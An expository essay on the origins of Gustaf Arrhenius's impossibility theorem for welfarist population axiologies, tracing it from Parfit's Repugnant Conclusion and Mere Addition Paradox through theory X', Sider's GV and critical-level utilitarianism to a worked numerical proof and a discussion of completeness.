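# The Origin of Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics: The 2000 Paper and Dissertation

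## From Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox to an impossibility theorem

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. Its central problem is how to rank possible populations, for instance whether a future with a few very happy people is better than one with a great many people whose lives are only just worth living. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, published in *Economics and Philosophy* in October 2000, that no ranking of populations by welfare alone can simultaneously meet six rules that most people would want to keep. In his Uppsala University doctoral dissertation, *Future Generations*, dated 17 April 2000, he proved four theorems of this kind about which populations are better and two more about which choices are wrong.

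### Populations and welfare

A population, in Arrhenius's usage, is a finite set of lives. A *population axiology* ranks all possible populations, which may differ in the number of people, their identities and their welfare, by the relation "is at least as good as". The ranking must be reflexive (every population is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). The 2000 paper is about *welfarist* axiologies, which rank populations by people's welfare alone. The dissertation also covers axiologies that give weight to liberty or fairness, because its conditions only apply where two populations are equally good in every respect apart from welfare.

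Welfare is how well a person's whole life goes for them. Arrhenius leaves open what makes a life go well, which could be pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. But the theorems require a dividing line between good lives and bad ones. A life has neutral welfare if it has the same welfare as a life with no good or bad components. Welfare above that level is positive, and welfare below it is negative. For a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, a life without either is neutral.

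Arrhenius considered other ways to define a neutral life and mostly rejected them. Under one definition, a life is neutral if adding it to a population makes the population neither better nor worse. But population axiologies disagree about whether an extra happy life adds value, and a definition shouldn't settle that disagreement. Under another, the benchmark is a life of complete unconsciousness, but someone who thinks welfare consists of a list of goods may reasonably think such a life is bad for the person who has it.

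The two simplest axiologies are the total view and the average view. Suppose n people have welfare levels u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. On the total view, the value of the population is the sum u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. On the average view, it is that sum divided by n. The two views always rank populations of the same size the same way, but they can rank populations of different sizes in opposite orders.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

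The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the standard objection to the total view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives that are barely worth living. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, so any population of more than a trillion people at welfare 1 would be better on this view. In general, a population of m people at a low level v is better than one of n people at a high level u whenever m is greater than nu/v.

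Henry Sidgwick observed this before Parfit, in the nineteenth century, when he wrote that utilitarians should let the population grow past the point where average happiness is highest, for as long as total happiness keeps rising. Little depends on Parfit's figure of ten billion, which was about twice the world's population when he wrote. He chose it to give a clear case to readers who think that the quantity of welfare stops mattering once there are enough people. Arrhenius drops the figure in the 2000 paper and states the conclusion for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare.

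The derivation assumes that a population at a given low level of welfare could always be larger. As far as Arrhenius knew, nobody had formally noted this premise. If there were a largest possible population size, no population could be larger than one of that many very happy people, and the total view would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius finds the premise easy to grant, since anyone who can imagine n people can imagine n + 1.

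A few philosophers accept the conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that most people, even in rich countries, live fairly close to the neutral level, so we shouldn't find a huge population just above that level repugnant. Arrhenius answers that this would only show that the present world is worse than we thought. It wouldn't affect the comparison between a population with very high welfare and one with very low welfare, which is what people find hard to accept. He adds a case that doesn't depend on how well off anyone is now. On Tännsjö's hedonistic version of the total view, enough lives, each consisting of one minute of slight happiness, are better than any perfectly equal population living as well as people in rich countries do. I think this is a good answer to Tännsjö's argument, though it won't persuade someone who also accepts the case of the one-minute lives.

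### Parfit's paradox

In chapter 19 of the same book, Parfit set out the Mere Addition Paradox, which is a problem for people who reject the total view. Three judgments that appeal to them contradict each other.

Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995), in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, quote Parfit's definition of "mere addition", which is the addition of people who have lives worth living, affect nobody else, and exist without any social injustice. Parfit's illustration is the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In world A, the Americas are empty. A+ is the same world with a second group living there, worse off than the first but with lives worth living, and neither group knows that the other exists. With invented numbers, A has 10 people at welfare 100, and A+ has those 10 plus another 10 at 50.

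Is A+ worse than A? It contains an inequality that A lacks. Parfit's reply was that whether inequality makes an outcome worse depends on how it comes about. If some existing people had sunk below the others, that would be bad. Here nobody has lost anything, and it is hard to claim that the people across the ocean should never have existed merely because strangers they will never hear of are better off. So A+ is not worse than A. (Parfit did not say that it is better.)

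In B, 20 people all have welfare 80. B looks better than A+ because the worse-off half gain 30 each, the better-off half lose only 20 each, and the inequality disappears. But B looks worse than A, since it has twice as many people and every one of them is worse off than anyone in A.

These judgments can't all be true. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, so A+ is worse than A after all. Giving up the judgment that B is worse than A doesn't help much, because we can repeat the same reasoning starting from B. We can add 20 more people at 40, level everyone at 64, and continue in the same way. After enough rounds, the population is vast and its members have lives barely worth living.

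### The version that opens the dissertation

Arrhenius begins the dissertation with a starker case, in which a generation tries to prevent overpopulation. It secures very high welfare for as many people as it had planned but fails to slow population growth, so a vast number of additional people have lives that are poor but still worth living. He asks whether this result was a failure. He gives no figures and labels the futures with different letters from Parfit's, so it is easier to use names and small numbers.

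| Future | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | the same 10 at 100, plus 1,000 at 1 | 2,000 | about 1.98 |
| Equal | 1,010 people at 3 | 3,030 | 3 |

Three judgments seem natural:

1. Small is better than Equal. Very high welfare for everyone beats a crowd of people who are all badly off.
2. Mixed is not worse than Small. The 10 have exactly what they had before, and the only difference is 1,000 extra people with lives worth living.
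3. Equal is not worse than Mixed. The 1,000 gain 2 each, which makes 2,000, while the 10 lose 97 each, which makes 970. Equal has the higher total, the higher average and no inequality.

If Equal is not worse than Mixed, and Mixed is not worse than Small, then Equal is not worse than Small, which contradicts the first judgment. This inference needs *completeness*, the assumption that of any two populations one is at least as good as the other. Without it, Mixed could be incomparable with both Equal and Small. But if Equal is better than Mixed, as many people would say, the contradiction follows without completeness, by the same steps as in Parfit's case.

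The total view avoids the paradox by denying the first judgment, and the average view does so by denying the second. Both simple views are therefore consistent, but each rejects a judgment that its critics won't give up.

Arrhenius stresses that this is not Parfit's own paradox. In the Atlantic example, the people in the Americas need not have lives close to the neutral level, whereas here the extra people's lives are barely worth living. Parfit doubted the second judgment in that case. In his referee report on the 2000 paper, which Arrhenius quotes in a footnote, Parfit wrote that most people "find it easy to believe" that A+ is the worse of the two when the added people are barely above the neutral level. He also doubted the third judgment in cases where the good things in life are of much lower quality in the equal population. Arrhenius replied that one can assume goods of the same quality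 in both populations, shared more evenly in the equal one.

Readers had often taken Parfit to hold a more general view, the *Mere Addition Principle*, on which adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng ascribed it to him, and Arrhenius and Bykvist listed him among its supporters in 1995. Arrhenius had corrected this by the time of the 2000 paper, based on what Parfit had told him.

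### From a paradox to an inconsistency proof

Ng had turned the puzzle into a general result with an informal argument in 1989, and the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson formally proved a similar result in 1991. As Arrhenius reports it, no axiology can at once satisfy the Mere Addition Principle, rank a perfectly equal population above an unequal one of the same size with a lower average, and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

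The reasoning about the three futures above generalises to any number n of people at welfare 100. By the Mere Addition Principle, adding m people at welfare 1 makes things no worse. If m is more than 48.5 times n, the average falls below 3. A population of the same size with everyone at 3 is then perfectly equal and has a higher average, so it is better than the mixed population. Given completeness, it is also better than the original n people at 100. So for any population at 100, there is a better one at 3, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

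This was already an impossibility result, but rejecting the Mere Addition Principle was an obvious way to avoid it. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, points out that every earlier paradox and proof had used some version of the principle, and that it is controversial. Ng suggested that people who can't accept the Repugnant Conclusion should reject the principle, and anyone who shares Parfit's doubts about lives barely worth living can do so without much regret. Arrhenius set out to find a proof that did not depend on it.

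The dissertation explains why a proof of this kind would matter. Philosophers commonly test a moral theory against considered judgments, the ones people keep after reflection. A standard worry is that this test is too weak, because the judgments firm enough to rely on are close to truisms and rule out only the wildest theories. The paradox suggests that the test may instead be too strict. If judgments that look like truisms contradict one another, no theory can agree with all of them, and on the usual account of moral justification no theory can be justified.

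Arrhenius, though, calls his own opening version of the paradox "hopelessly vague" and of rhetorical value at most. To turn it into a theorem, one has to state each judgment as an exact condition, make each condition as undemanding as possible, and then prove that no axiology meets them all. He calls these *adequacy conditions*, meaning requirements that any acceptable axiology has to satisfy. The less a condition demands, the harder it is to reject, and the more informative a contradiction becomes. For example, claiming that extra happy people do not make a population worse commits one to less than claiming that they make it better.

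### What comes from Arrow

A famous model for this form of argument is *Social Choice and Individual Values*, by the American economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow sought a rule that turns each person's ranking of some options into one ranking for society, and he set four conditions. The rule must work for any combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers x to y, society must prefer x to y. Society's ranking of x against y may depend only on how individuals rank those two. No single person may dictate the result. Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people greater than one.

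Arrhenius takes his vocabulary for orderings from Amartya Sen, who developed Arrow's theory in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). In the 2000 paper, Arrhenius also requires an axiology to rank every logically possible population, and refers the reader to Arrow's unrestricted domain condition. Both conditions prevent a theory from escaping a contradiction by not covering awkward examples.

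But the parallel with Arrow's theorem is fairly loose. Arrow's domain consists of all the combinations of rankings that a fixed group of people might hold, while Arrhenius's consists of populations of varying size. Arrhenius starts from facts about how well people's lives go, rather than from voters' preferences, and asks which ranking of populations could adequately reflect those facts.

Arrow-style impossibility results depend on limiting the information about welfare. They hold when there is no *interpersonal comparability*, meaning that it makes no sense to say one person is better off than another. They hold even if each person's own welfare is measurable on an interval scale, which lets us compare the sizes of that person's gains and losses. The standard remedy is to allow comparisons between people. We can then add up gains and losses across individuals, and the results no longer rule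 out principles such as the total view for populations of a fixed size.

Arrhenius assumes from the start that welfare can be compared between people. Some of his conditions require this, since they involve one person having higher welfare than another. In the 1999 paper, he says that allowing such comparisons avoids Arrow's theorem but not his own. In the 2000 paper, he rejects a possible escape from his theorem, which is to say that many populations are incomparable because welfare can't be compared between people. He replies that this would make far too many populations incomparable and would bring back the Arrow-style results, which arise even when the number of people is fixed.

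The texts differ in how much measurement of welfare their theorems need beyond comparability. The 2000 paper refers to average welfare, so it needs an interval scale. The zero point on such a scale is arbitrary, and moving it can change how totals compare but not how averages compare. For example, one person at 10 has the same total welfare as two people at 5. Adding 10 to every number, as an interval scale permits, makes the totals 20 and 30, but the single person still has the higher average (20 against 15). The conditions in the 1999 paper and the dissertation need only an ordering of lives by "has at least as high welfare as", and some pairs of lives may be incomparable. This matters because the philosopher James Griffin had proposed to dissolve Parfit's paradox by denying that welfare is always measurable in the way that totals and averages require.

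### The order of the texts

The texts did not appear in the order in which Arrhenius wrote them.

- **June 1995.** Arrhenius, then at the University of Toronto, gives a talk at the Canadian Philosophical Association's meeting in Montreal. It presents early versions of material that went into both the 1995 report and the 2000 paper.
- **August 1995.** Arrhenius and Bykvist finish a report for a Swedish research project on the ethics of energy use. It introduces the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, and it still treats the Mere Addition Principle as very compelling.
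- **1998.** A draft of the 2000 paper exists, after further talks in Lille (1996) and New Orleans (1997).
- **1999.** The 1999 paper appears in a volume for the seventy-fifth birthday of Ann-Mari Henschen-Dahlquist.
- **1999 or 2000.** Arrhenius (2000), in *Population axiology*, a thesis at Toronto, proves that no population axiology satisfies all of its conditions. The 2000 paper cites the thesis as 1999, but a catalogue entry gives 2000.
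- **17 April 2000.** Arrhenius signs the Uppsala dissertation, which cites the 2000 paper as forthcoming.
- **October 2000.** The 2000 paper appears.

The 1999 paper was published before the 2000 paper, but it improves on the 2000 paper's 1998 draft. In the 1999 paper, Arrhenius names two drawbacks of the earlier theorem, which requires welfare to be measurable on an interval scale and assumes completeness. The 1999 theorem does not need either assumption.

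## How the failures of earlier theories supplied the conditions

Arrhenius spends the first half of the 2000 paper on three theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Each has another consequence that he finds unacceptable, and most of the conditions in his theorem rule out such a consequence.

### Theory X'

In 1983 Thomas Hurka suggested that extra people might have diminishing value. *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (Sider 1991) explains that Hurka started from animal species. We work hard to save the last few members of an endangered species, but we care much less about one more member of a common one. If something similar holds for people, extra happy people improve a small population a lot and a large one hardly at all. Such a theory behaves like the total view when there are few people and like the average view when there are many.

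Ng (1989), in *What should we do about future generations?*, turned this idea into a formula, which he called theory X'. If n people have average welfare Q, the value of the population is f(n) × Q, where

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, for some k between 0 and 1.

The total view multiplies Q by n. Theory X' avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by using a multiplier that rises less with each additional person and never reaches 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.9, that ceiling is 10, so a population at welfare 1 is worth less than 10, however large it is, while ten people at 100 are worth about 651.

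Now start with a single person at 100, keep k = 0.9, and compare two possible additions.

| Added to one person at 100 | f(n) | Average welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Two people at +1 | 2.71 | 34 | about 92 |
| One person at −1 | 1.9 | 49.5 | about 94 |

Adding the unhappy person is better than adding the two happy ones, so theory X' implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

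The amounts of welfare in this example are tiny, but larger populations give much worse results. Suppose there are already 1,000 people at 100. Adding 1,000 people at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one person at −1,000 lowers it only to about 98.9. At this size the multiplier is practically constant, so theory X', like the average view, ranks adding one terrible life above adding 1,000 excellent ones.

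Ng granted that theory X' violates the Mere Addition Principle. He thought a value of k close to one would limit the violations to less compelling cases, in which the existing population is very large or the newcomers are much worse off. In the dissertation, Arrhenius doubts that this is enough. Even with k = 0.99, the theory implies that adding a billion people to an existing billion makes things worse when the newcomers have 75 percent of the others' welfare.

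The theory also goes wrong when everyone is badly off. With k = 0.9, one person at −100 has a value of −100. Adding a second person at −1 raises the average to −50.5 and the value to about −96, so creating an unhappy person counts as an improvement. Parfit had rejected the average view because of a similar case, in which tyrants torment nearly everyone and promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. On the average view, people ought to have those children. For this reason Arrhenius doubts Ng's suggestion that theory X' might be the theory Parfit was looking for.

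Ng did not adopt theory X' himself. He found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and recommended the total view for impartial comparisons. Spears and Stefánsson's *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021) gives another reason for caution about theories of this type. It combines them with a few very weak instances of mere addition and plausible estimates of how many people will ever live and how well. The theories then imply conclusions that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

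### Principle GV

Sider designed his theory in response to an argument by James Hudson. Suppose someone creates a hermit who has a good life and never meets anyone. On the average view, whether this makes the world better depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, because the average includes everyone who ever lives. Hudson found this absurd and claimed that every compromise between the total and average views would have the same problem.

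Sider's counterexample discounts people by rank. It lists those with positive or zero welfare from best off to worst off (u₁, u₂, …) and those with negative welfare from worst off to best off (v₁, v₂, …). The value of the population is

GV = (u₁ + ku₂ + k²u₃ + …) + (v₁ + kv₂ + k²v₃ + …), with k again between 0 and 1.

An equal population at a positive level u is always worth less than u/(1 − k), so the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also satisfies the Mere Addition Principle, because adding a happy person leaves at least as much welfare at each existing place on the list and adds a positive entry at the end, even though everyone below the new person moves down a place and counts for less.

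GV's weakness is that it gives the most weight to the best-off people. With k = 0.5, two people with welfare 10 each have a value of 10 + 5 = 15. If one has 13 and the other 5, the value is 13 + 2.5 = 15.5. GV therefore ranks the second population higher, although it is unequal and has a lower total (18 against 20). This is the *Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion*, that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

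Sider thought the most plausible versions would have k close to one. The problem then looks minor in the two-person case, since at k = 0.99 the better-off person must gain more than 4.95 to make up for the other's loss of 5. But the weights shrink with every rank, so the problem returns in large populations. If 1,000 people are at 100, and one is raised to 101 while 100 others are lowered to 1, then with k = 0.99 the gain counts for 1 and the losses together count for only about 0.74.

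Arrhenius adds a case about suffering, based on a suggestion by his colleague Krister Bykvist. If a world already contains a great many hellish lives, further ones have almost no weight, while the first happy life has full weight. With k = 0.5 and ten people already at −100, adding one life at +1 outweighs adding any number of lives at −100.

Sider did not advocate GV, partly because of its extreme results for distributive justice. He needed it only to refute Hudson's general claim, which it does. He still hoped that a better compromise was "just around the bend". In the 2000 paper, Arrhenius responds to this phrase by saying that an impossibility theorem is around the bend instead.

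### Critical levels

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson made a simpler change to the total view. In the basic version of their *critical-level utilitarianism*, one subtracts a fixed positive number c, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up:

CLU = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c).

If c is above the level of a life barely worth living, every such life has negative value and a huge population of them is very bad, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. Populations of the same size rank as they do on the total view, so the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion doesn't arise either.

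But adding a life with welfare between zero and c makes the population worse, even though that life is good for the person who lives it. If c is 10, adding ten people at 5 changes the value by 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, while adding one person at −10 changes it by −20, so it is better to add the unhappy person.

The unhappy lives can be arbitrarily bad. A thousand people at −100 have a value of −110,000. People at 9 count −1 each, so a population of 110,001 of them is worse, although all their lives are worth living. The theory can also rank an outcome as worse even though everyone who already existed is better off. Ten people at 5 have a value of −50. If they rise to 6 and 20 others join them at 6, the value falls to −120.

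The level is difficult to choose because it has to be high enough to block the Repugnant Conclusion, but low enough that adding clearly good lives isn't bad. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson therefore also proposed a range of levels. Under this proposal, one population is better than another of a different size only if it is better at every level in the range. This avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, but only by making the populations incomparable. With a range from 0 to 10, for instance, ten people at 100 are neither better nor worse than 2,000 people at 1. Arrhenius objects that most people find the first population clearly better.

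### Maximin

*Maximin*, which ranks populations by the welfare of their worst-off member, avoids the Repugnant, Sadistic and Anti-Egalitarian Conclusions, which none of these three theories does. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because it ranks a population with very high welfare above any population with very low welfare. It avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion because it ranks a perfectly equal population above an unequal one with a lower average, since somebody in the unequal population must be below the equal population's level. It avoids the Sadistic Conclusion because adding unhappy people can't leave the worst-off person at a higher level than adding happy people would.

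Under maximin, one person can outweigh everyone else. A million people at welfare level 100 and one person at −1 are worse than a million and one people at 1, and the same is true if the million is replaced by a trillion. Arrhenius rules this out with the *Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle*, which requires that there be some number n such that adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare. Because n can be arbitrarily large, the principle permits giving the badly off a great deal of extra weight and excludes only theories on which no number would be enough.

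### Replacing the Mere Addition Principle

Theory X' and critical-level utilitarianism respect equality but violate the Mere Addition Principle, while GV does the reverse. Each fails one requirement because, as Ng's inconsistency result shows, no theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion can meet both. Arrhenius had to decide which requirement to drop.

The main argument for the Mere Addition Principle is the one from Parfit's Atlantic example, that nobody has lost anything. Hudson's hermit also makes it seem strange that the value of a happy life could depend on people long dead. (GV doesn't fully escape this. Sider notes that if we create two hermits, the welfare of the Egyptians affects how much each hermit counts relative to the other.)

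Arrhenius cites several authors who had rejected the principle. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson would give it up rather than accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Christoph Fehige held that a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference, while a frustrated one is bad. On that view, it is intrinsically wrong to create anyone who will have even one frustrated preference, as practically everyone does.

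So Arrhenius drops the principle and requires only that a theory avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. A theory may hold that adding happy people makes a population worse, as long as this is never worse than adding unhappy people.

Some philosophers reject even that. Carlson (1998), in *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics*, considers a large population with a very high quality of life and compares adding an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living with adding a single person whose welfare is just below zero. It does not seem unreasonable to him to call the first result worse, since the vast majority of lives would then be barely worth living, whereas in the second almost everyone has an excellent life and nobody is very unhappy.

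Arrhenius suspects that this argument persuades people because they tend to think of lives barely worth living as bad for those who live them, which by definition they are not. That may explain some people's reaction, but others, including many critics of mere addition, agree that these lives are good for those who live them and still think that the population has become worse. Arrhenius concedes that Carlson may have given us reason to distrust such general intuitions, and to resist the requirement in particular cases. He adds that this wouldn't rescue the average view or theory X', since both rank even terrible lives above excellent ones. The dissertation has a weaker condition that forbids only extreme cases of this sort.

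The Mere Addition Principle says that adding happy people never makes a population worse. If adding unhappy people also never makes it better, then, given completeness, adding happy people is always at least as good as adding unhappy people. So anyone who accepts the principle and this modest claim about unhappy people must also reject the Sadistic Conclusion. The converse fails, because maximin avoids the Sadistic Conclusion but violates the Mere Addition Principle. Under maximin, adding one person at welfare level 1 to a population at level 100 makes it worse, since it lowers the level of the worst off.

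However, Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, prove that the converse holds under four assumptions:

- **Social order.** The ranking is complete, transitive and reflexive.
- **Continuity.** Small enough changes in people's welfare do not overturn a strict ranking.
- **Same-number Pareto.** Of two populations of the same size, one is better if somebody has higher welfare in it and nobody has lower.
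- **Consistent Expansion.** If adding some people at a given level makes a population worse, then adding some larger number at that level makes it worse still.

Suppose a theory violates the Mere Addition Principle, so that adding one person with positive welfare makes some population worse. By Pareto, adding one person at zero is worse still. By Consistent Expansion, adding some larger number of people at zero is even worse than adding one. By Continuity, we can then move the single person slightly below zero and the larger group slightly above it without changing the ranking. The theory therefore implies that adding one unhappy person is better than adding several happy ones.

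The example against theory X' follows this pattern. Adding one person at 0 to the person at 100 gives a value of 95, and adding two gives about 90. The gap is large enough that the first population still has the higher value if its added person is at −1 and the two added in the second are at +1.

So the new requirement is logically weaker, but perhaps not by much in practice. The 2000 paper does not assume continuity or Consistent Expansion. Its closest counterpart to Consistent Expansion is the Addition Principle in the table below. Maximin satisfies the Addition Principle but not Consistent Expansion, because adding a second person at the same low level does not change the worst-off level. Maximin is also the only theory that Franz and Spears name as violating mere addition while avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion. The Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle excludes it. Franz and Spears say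 that no theory economists have seriously proposed rejects their assumptions.

A critic of mere addition could also doubt the new requirement. If adding people with poor but worthwhile lives makes things worse, then Arrhenius is comparing two bad changes, and it is not obvious why any amount of one must be preferable to any amount of the other. Bossert, whom Franz and Spears quote, accepts the Sadistic Conclusion on roughly this ground. He remarks that neither addition is very attractive to a defender of critical levels.

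### The six requirements

Two of the six requirements, the Dominance Principle and the Addition Principle, do not come from the failures of earlier theories. The Dominance Principle rules out perverse rankings, such as one on which higher welfare makes a population worse. Arrhenius includes the Addition Principle because, as far as he knows, every welfarist axiology in the literature implies it. He checks the total and average views and the three theories above, and finds that they imply the slightly stronger claim that the second addition is worse, not just at least as bad.

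Arrhenius also weakens the requirement about equality. Ng's Non-Antiegalitarianism requires the equal population to be better than the unequal one, while avoiding the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion requires only that it be no worse.

| Requirement | In plain words | A theory that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance Principle | If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first has higher welfare than anyone in the second, the first is better. | None of those above |
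| Addition Principle | If it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the original people, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are even worse off. | None of those above |
| Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle | For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare. | Maximin |
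| Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion | It must not be true that for every perfectly equal population with very high welfare, some population with very low positive welfare is better. | Total view |
| Avoid the Sadistic Conclusion | It must never be better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare. | Average view, theory X', critical-level utilitarianism |
| Avoid the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | A perfectly equal population must never be worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average. | Principle GV |

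## The theorem of the 2000 paper and its proof

The theorem is that no welfarist axiology satisfies the Dominance, Addition and Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principles and also avoids the Repugnant, Sadistic and Anti-Egalitarian Conclusions. Arrhenius proves it by supposing that some axiology meets all six requirements and deriving a contradiction.

The proof assumes little about which lives are possible. There must be lives with very high welfare, lives with slightly negative welfare, and lives at four or more levels that all count as very low but positive. In the example below, very high welfare is 100, slightly negative welfare is −1, and the four very low levels are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

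Two of the requirements guarantee that a population or a number exists but don't specify its size. If an axiology avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, there is a perfectly equal population with very high welfare such that no population with very low positive welfare is better. We can call this population A and suppose it has 10 members. By the Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle, there is a number n of very happy people whose addition makes up for adding one slightly unhappy person, and we can suppose n is 5. A third number, m, can be as large as the proof requires, and 1,500 is enough here.

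| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 |
| A' | 5 people at 100 |
| B | 6 people at 4 |
| C | 1,505 people at 3 |
| D | 1,515 people at 4 |
| E | 1 person at −1 |
| F | 1,500 people at 1 |
| G | 1,515 people at 2 |

Below, "A + B" means the population made up of both groups.

### First half: a few at 4 or many at 3

The first half shows that A + B is at least as good as A + C.

1. A is at least as good as D, because the axiology avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and we chose A accordingly.
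2. D is at least as good as A + C, because the axiology avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. Both populations have 1,515 members. D is perfectly equal at 4, while A + C is unequal and has an average of 5,515/1,515, or about 3.64.
3. By transitivity, A is at least as good as A + C.
4. Now suppose that A + B is worse than A + C. Then A + B is also worse than A, so it is bad to add the six people at 4.
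5. By the Addition Principle, it is at least as bad to add a greater number of people who are even worse off, such as the 1,505 people at 3. So A + B is at least as good as A + C, which contradicts the supposition.

The third step implies only that the people in C don't make things better, not that they make things worse. Even this is a substantial claim, and a defender of the total view will deny it.

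### Second half: closing the circle

The second half arranges five populations in a circle.

1. G is at least as good as A + A' + F, because the axiology avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. Both have 1,515 members, and the unequal population's average is 3,000/1,515, or about 1.98, which is just below 2.
2. A + A' + F is at least as good as A + A' + E, because the axiology avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. The first adds happy people to A + A', and the second adds an unhappy person.
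3. A + A' + E is at least as good as A + B, by the Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle. The first adds five people at 100 and one at −1 to A, and the second adds six people at 4.
4. A + B is at least as good as A + C, as the first half showed.
5. A + C is better than G, by the Dominance Principle. They are the same size, and everyone in A + C has at least 3 while everyone in G has 2.

The first two links imply that G is at least as good as A + A' + E, but the other three imply that A + A' + E is better than G. These conclusions contradict each other, so no axiology meets all six requirements.

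The numbers 10 and 5 don't matter, because if the requirements had given us a million and a billion, we could have chosen a larger m. As m grows, the average of A + C falls towards 3 and the average of A + A' + F falls towards 1, so they eventually drop below 4 and 2. In this example, that happens when m is above 955 for the first and above 1,470 for the second. We have to use the same m for both, because the Dominance Principle applies to A + C and G only if they are the same size.

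### Where three theories leave the circle

The table lists the five populations in order and gives the value of each under the total view, critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 10, and maximin, where a population's value is the welfare of its worst-off person.

| Population | Total view | Critical level of 10 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3,030 | −12,120 | 2 |
| A + A' + F | 3,000 | −12,150 | 1 |
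| A + A' + E | 1,499 | 1,339 | −1 |
| A + B | 1,024 | 864 | 4 |
| A + C | 5,515 | −9,635 | 3 |

To satisfy every link, the numbers in a column must never rise on the way down, but the last must be higher than the first. This is impossible, so every theory that assigns values to populations must break at least one link.

On the total view, the number rises between A + B and A + C. That link depends on the first half of the proof, whose first step the total view rejects because D has a total of 6,060 and A only 1,000. Starting with a larger A wouldn't help, because D could be made larger too.

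Critical-level utilitarianism breaks the second link. The 1,500 people in F count for −9 each, or −13,500 altogether, while the unhappy person in E counts for only −11. Maximin breaks the third link, since it ranks populations by their worst-off member, who is at −1 however many people at 100 are added.

Each of these theories meets the other five requirements. So if we drop the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, or to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, or the Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle, the remaining five are consistent.

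### Completeness

Arrhenius accepts that the proof fails without completeness. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion only requires that D is not better than A. The proof requires that A is at least as good as D, which doesn't follow if the two might be incomparable. The same problem arises wherever the proof relies on avoiding the Sadistic or the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, and again at the end of the first half, where the proof moves from "not worse" to "at least as good".

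The critical-level view with a range of levels uses this gap. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) developed it in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, partly in response to the philosopher John Broome, who had argued that no single fixed level is satisfactory. Adding someone whose welfare is above the range makes a population better, and adding someone whose welfare is below it makes the population worse. If the added person's welfare is within the range, the view does not rank the new population against the original.

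With critical levels ranging from 0 to 10, the circle splits into two separate rankings. Among the populations of 1,515, A + C is better than G, which is better than A + A' + F. Among the populations of 16, A + A' + E is better than A + B. But the view doesn't rank any of the large populations against any of the small ones, because the large ones have more value at a critical level of 0 and the small ones have more at 10. The view meets all six requirements as the 2000 paper words them, so the proof depends on completeness.

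Arrhenius replies that a welfarist who appeals to incomparability needs a reason for it that has to do with welfare. He rejects one such reason, that welfare can't be compared between people. Another possible reason he considers in the dissertation is that some pairs of lives may be incomparable in welfare, in which case populations of such lives could be incomparable too. He grants that this is possible, but finds it bizarre to call a life with very high welfare incomparable to one with very low welfare, or a hellish life incomparable to a good one. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson can't use this reason, since they represent every life's welfare by a number on a common scale.

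The range also produces incomparability where it is hard to believe. A thousand people at −100 are neither better nor worse than 110,001 people at 9, although everyone in the first population has a terrible life and everyone in the second has a good one. The dissertation's conditions rule this out by requiring, for example, that adding happy people be *at least as good as* adding unhappy people, not merely never worse.

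Blackorby and colleagues justify the range by saying that a single critical level may be too much to ask for. This seems a better reason to be unsure where the level lies than to think that populations are incomparable. If there is one correct level that we don't know, the problem returns, because every level in the range leads to either the Repugnant or the Sadistic Conclusion.

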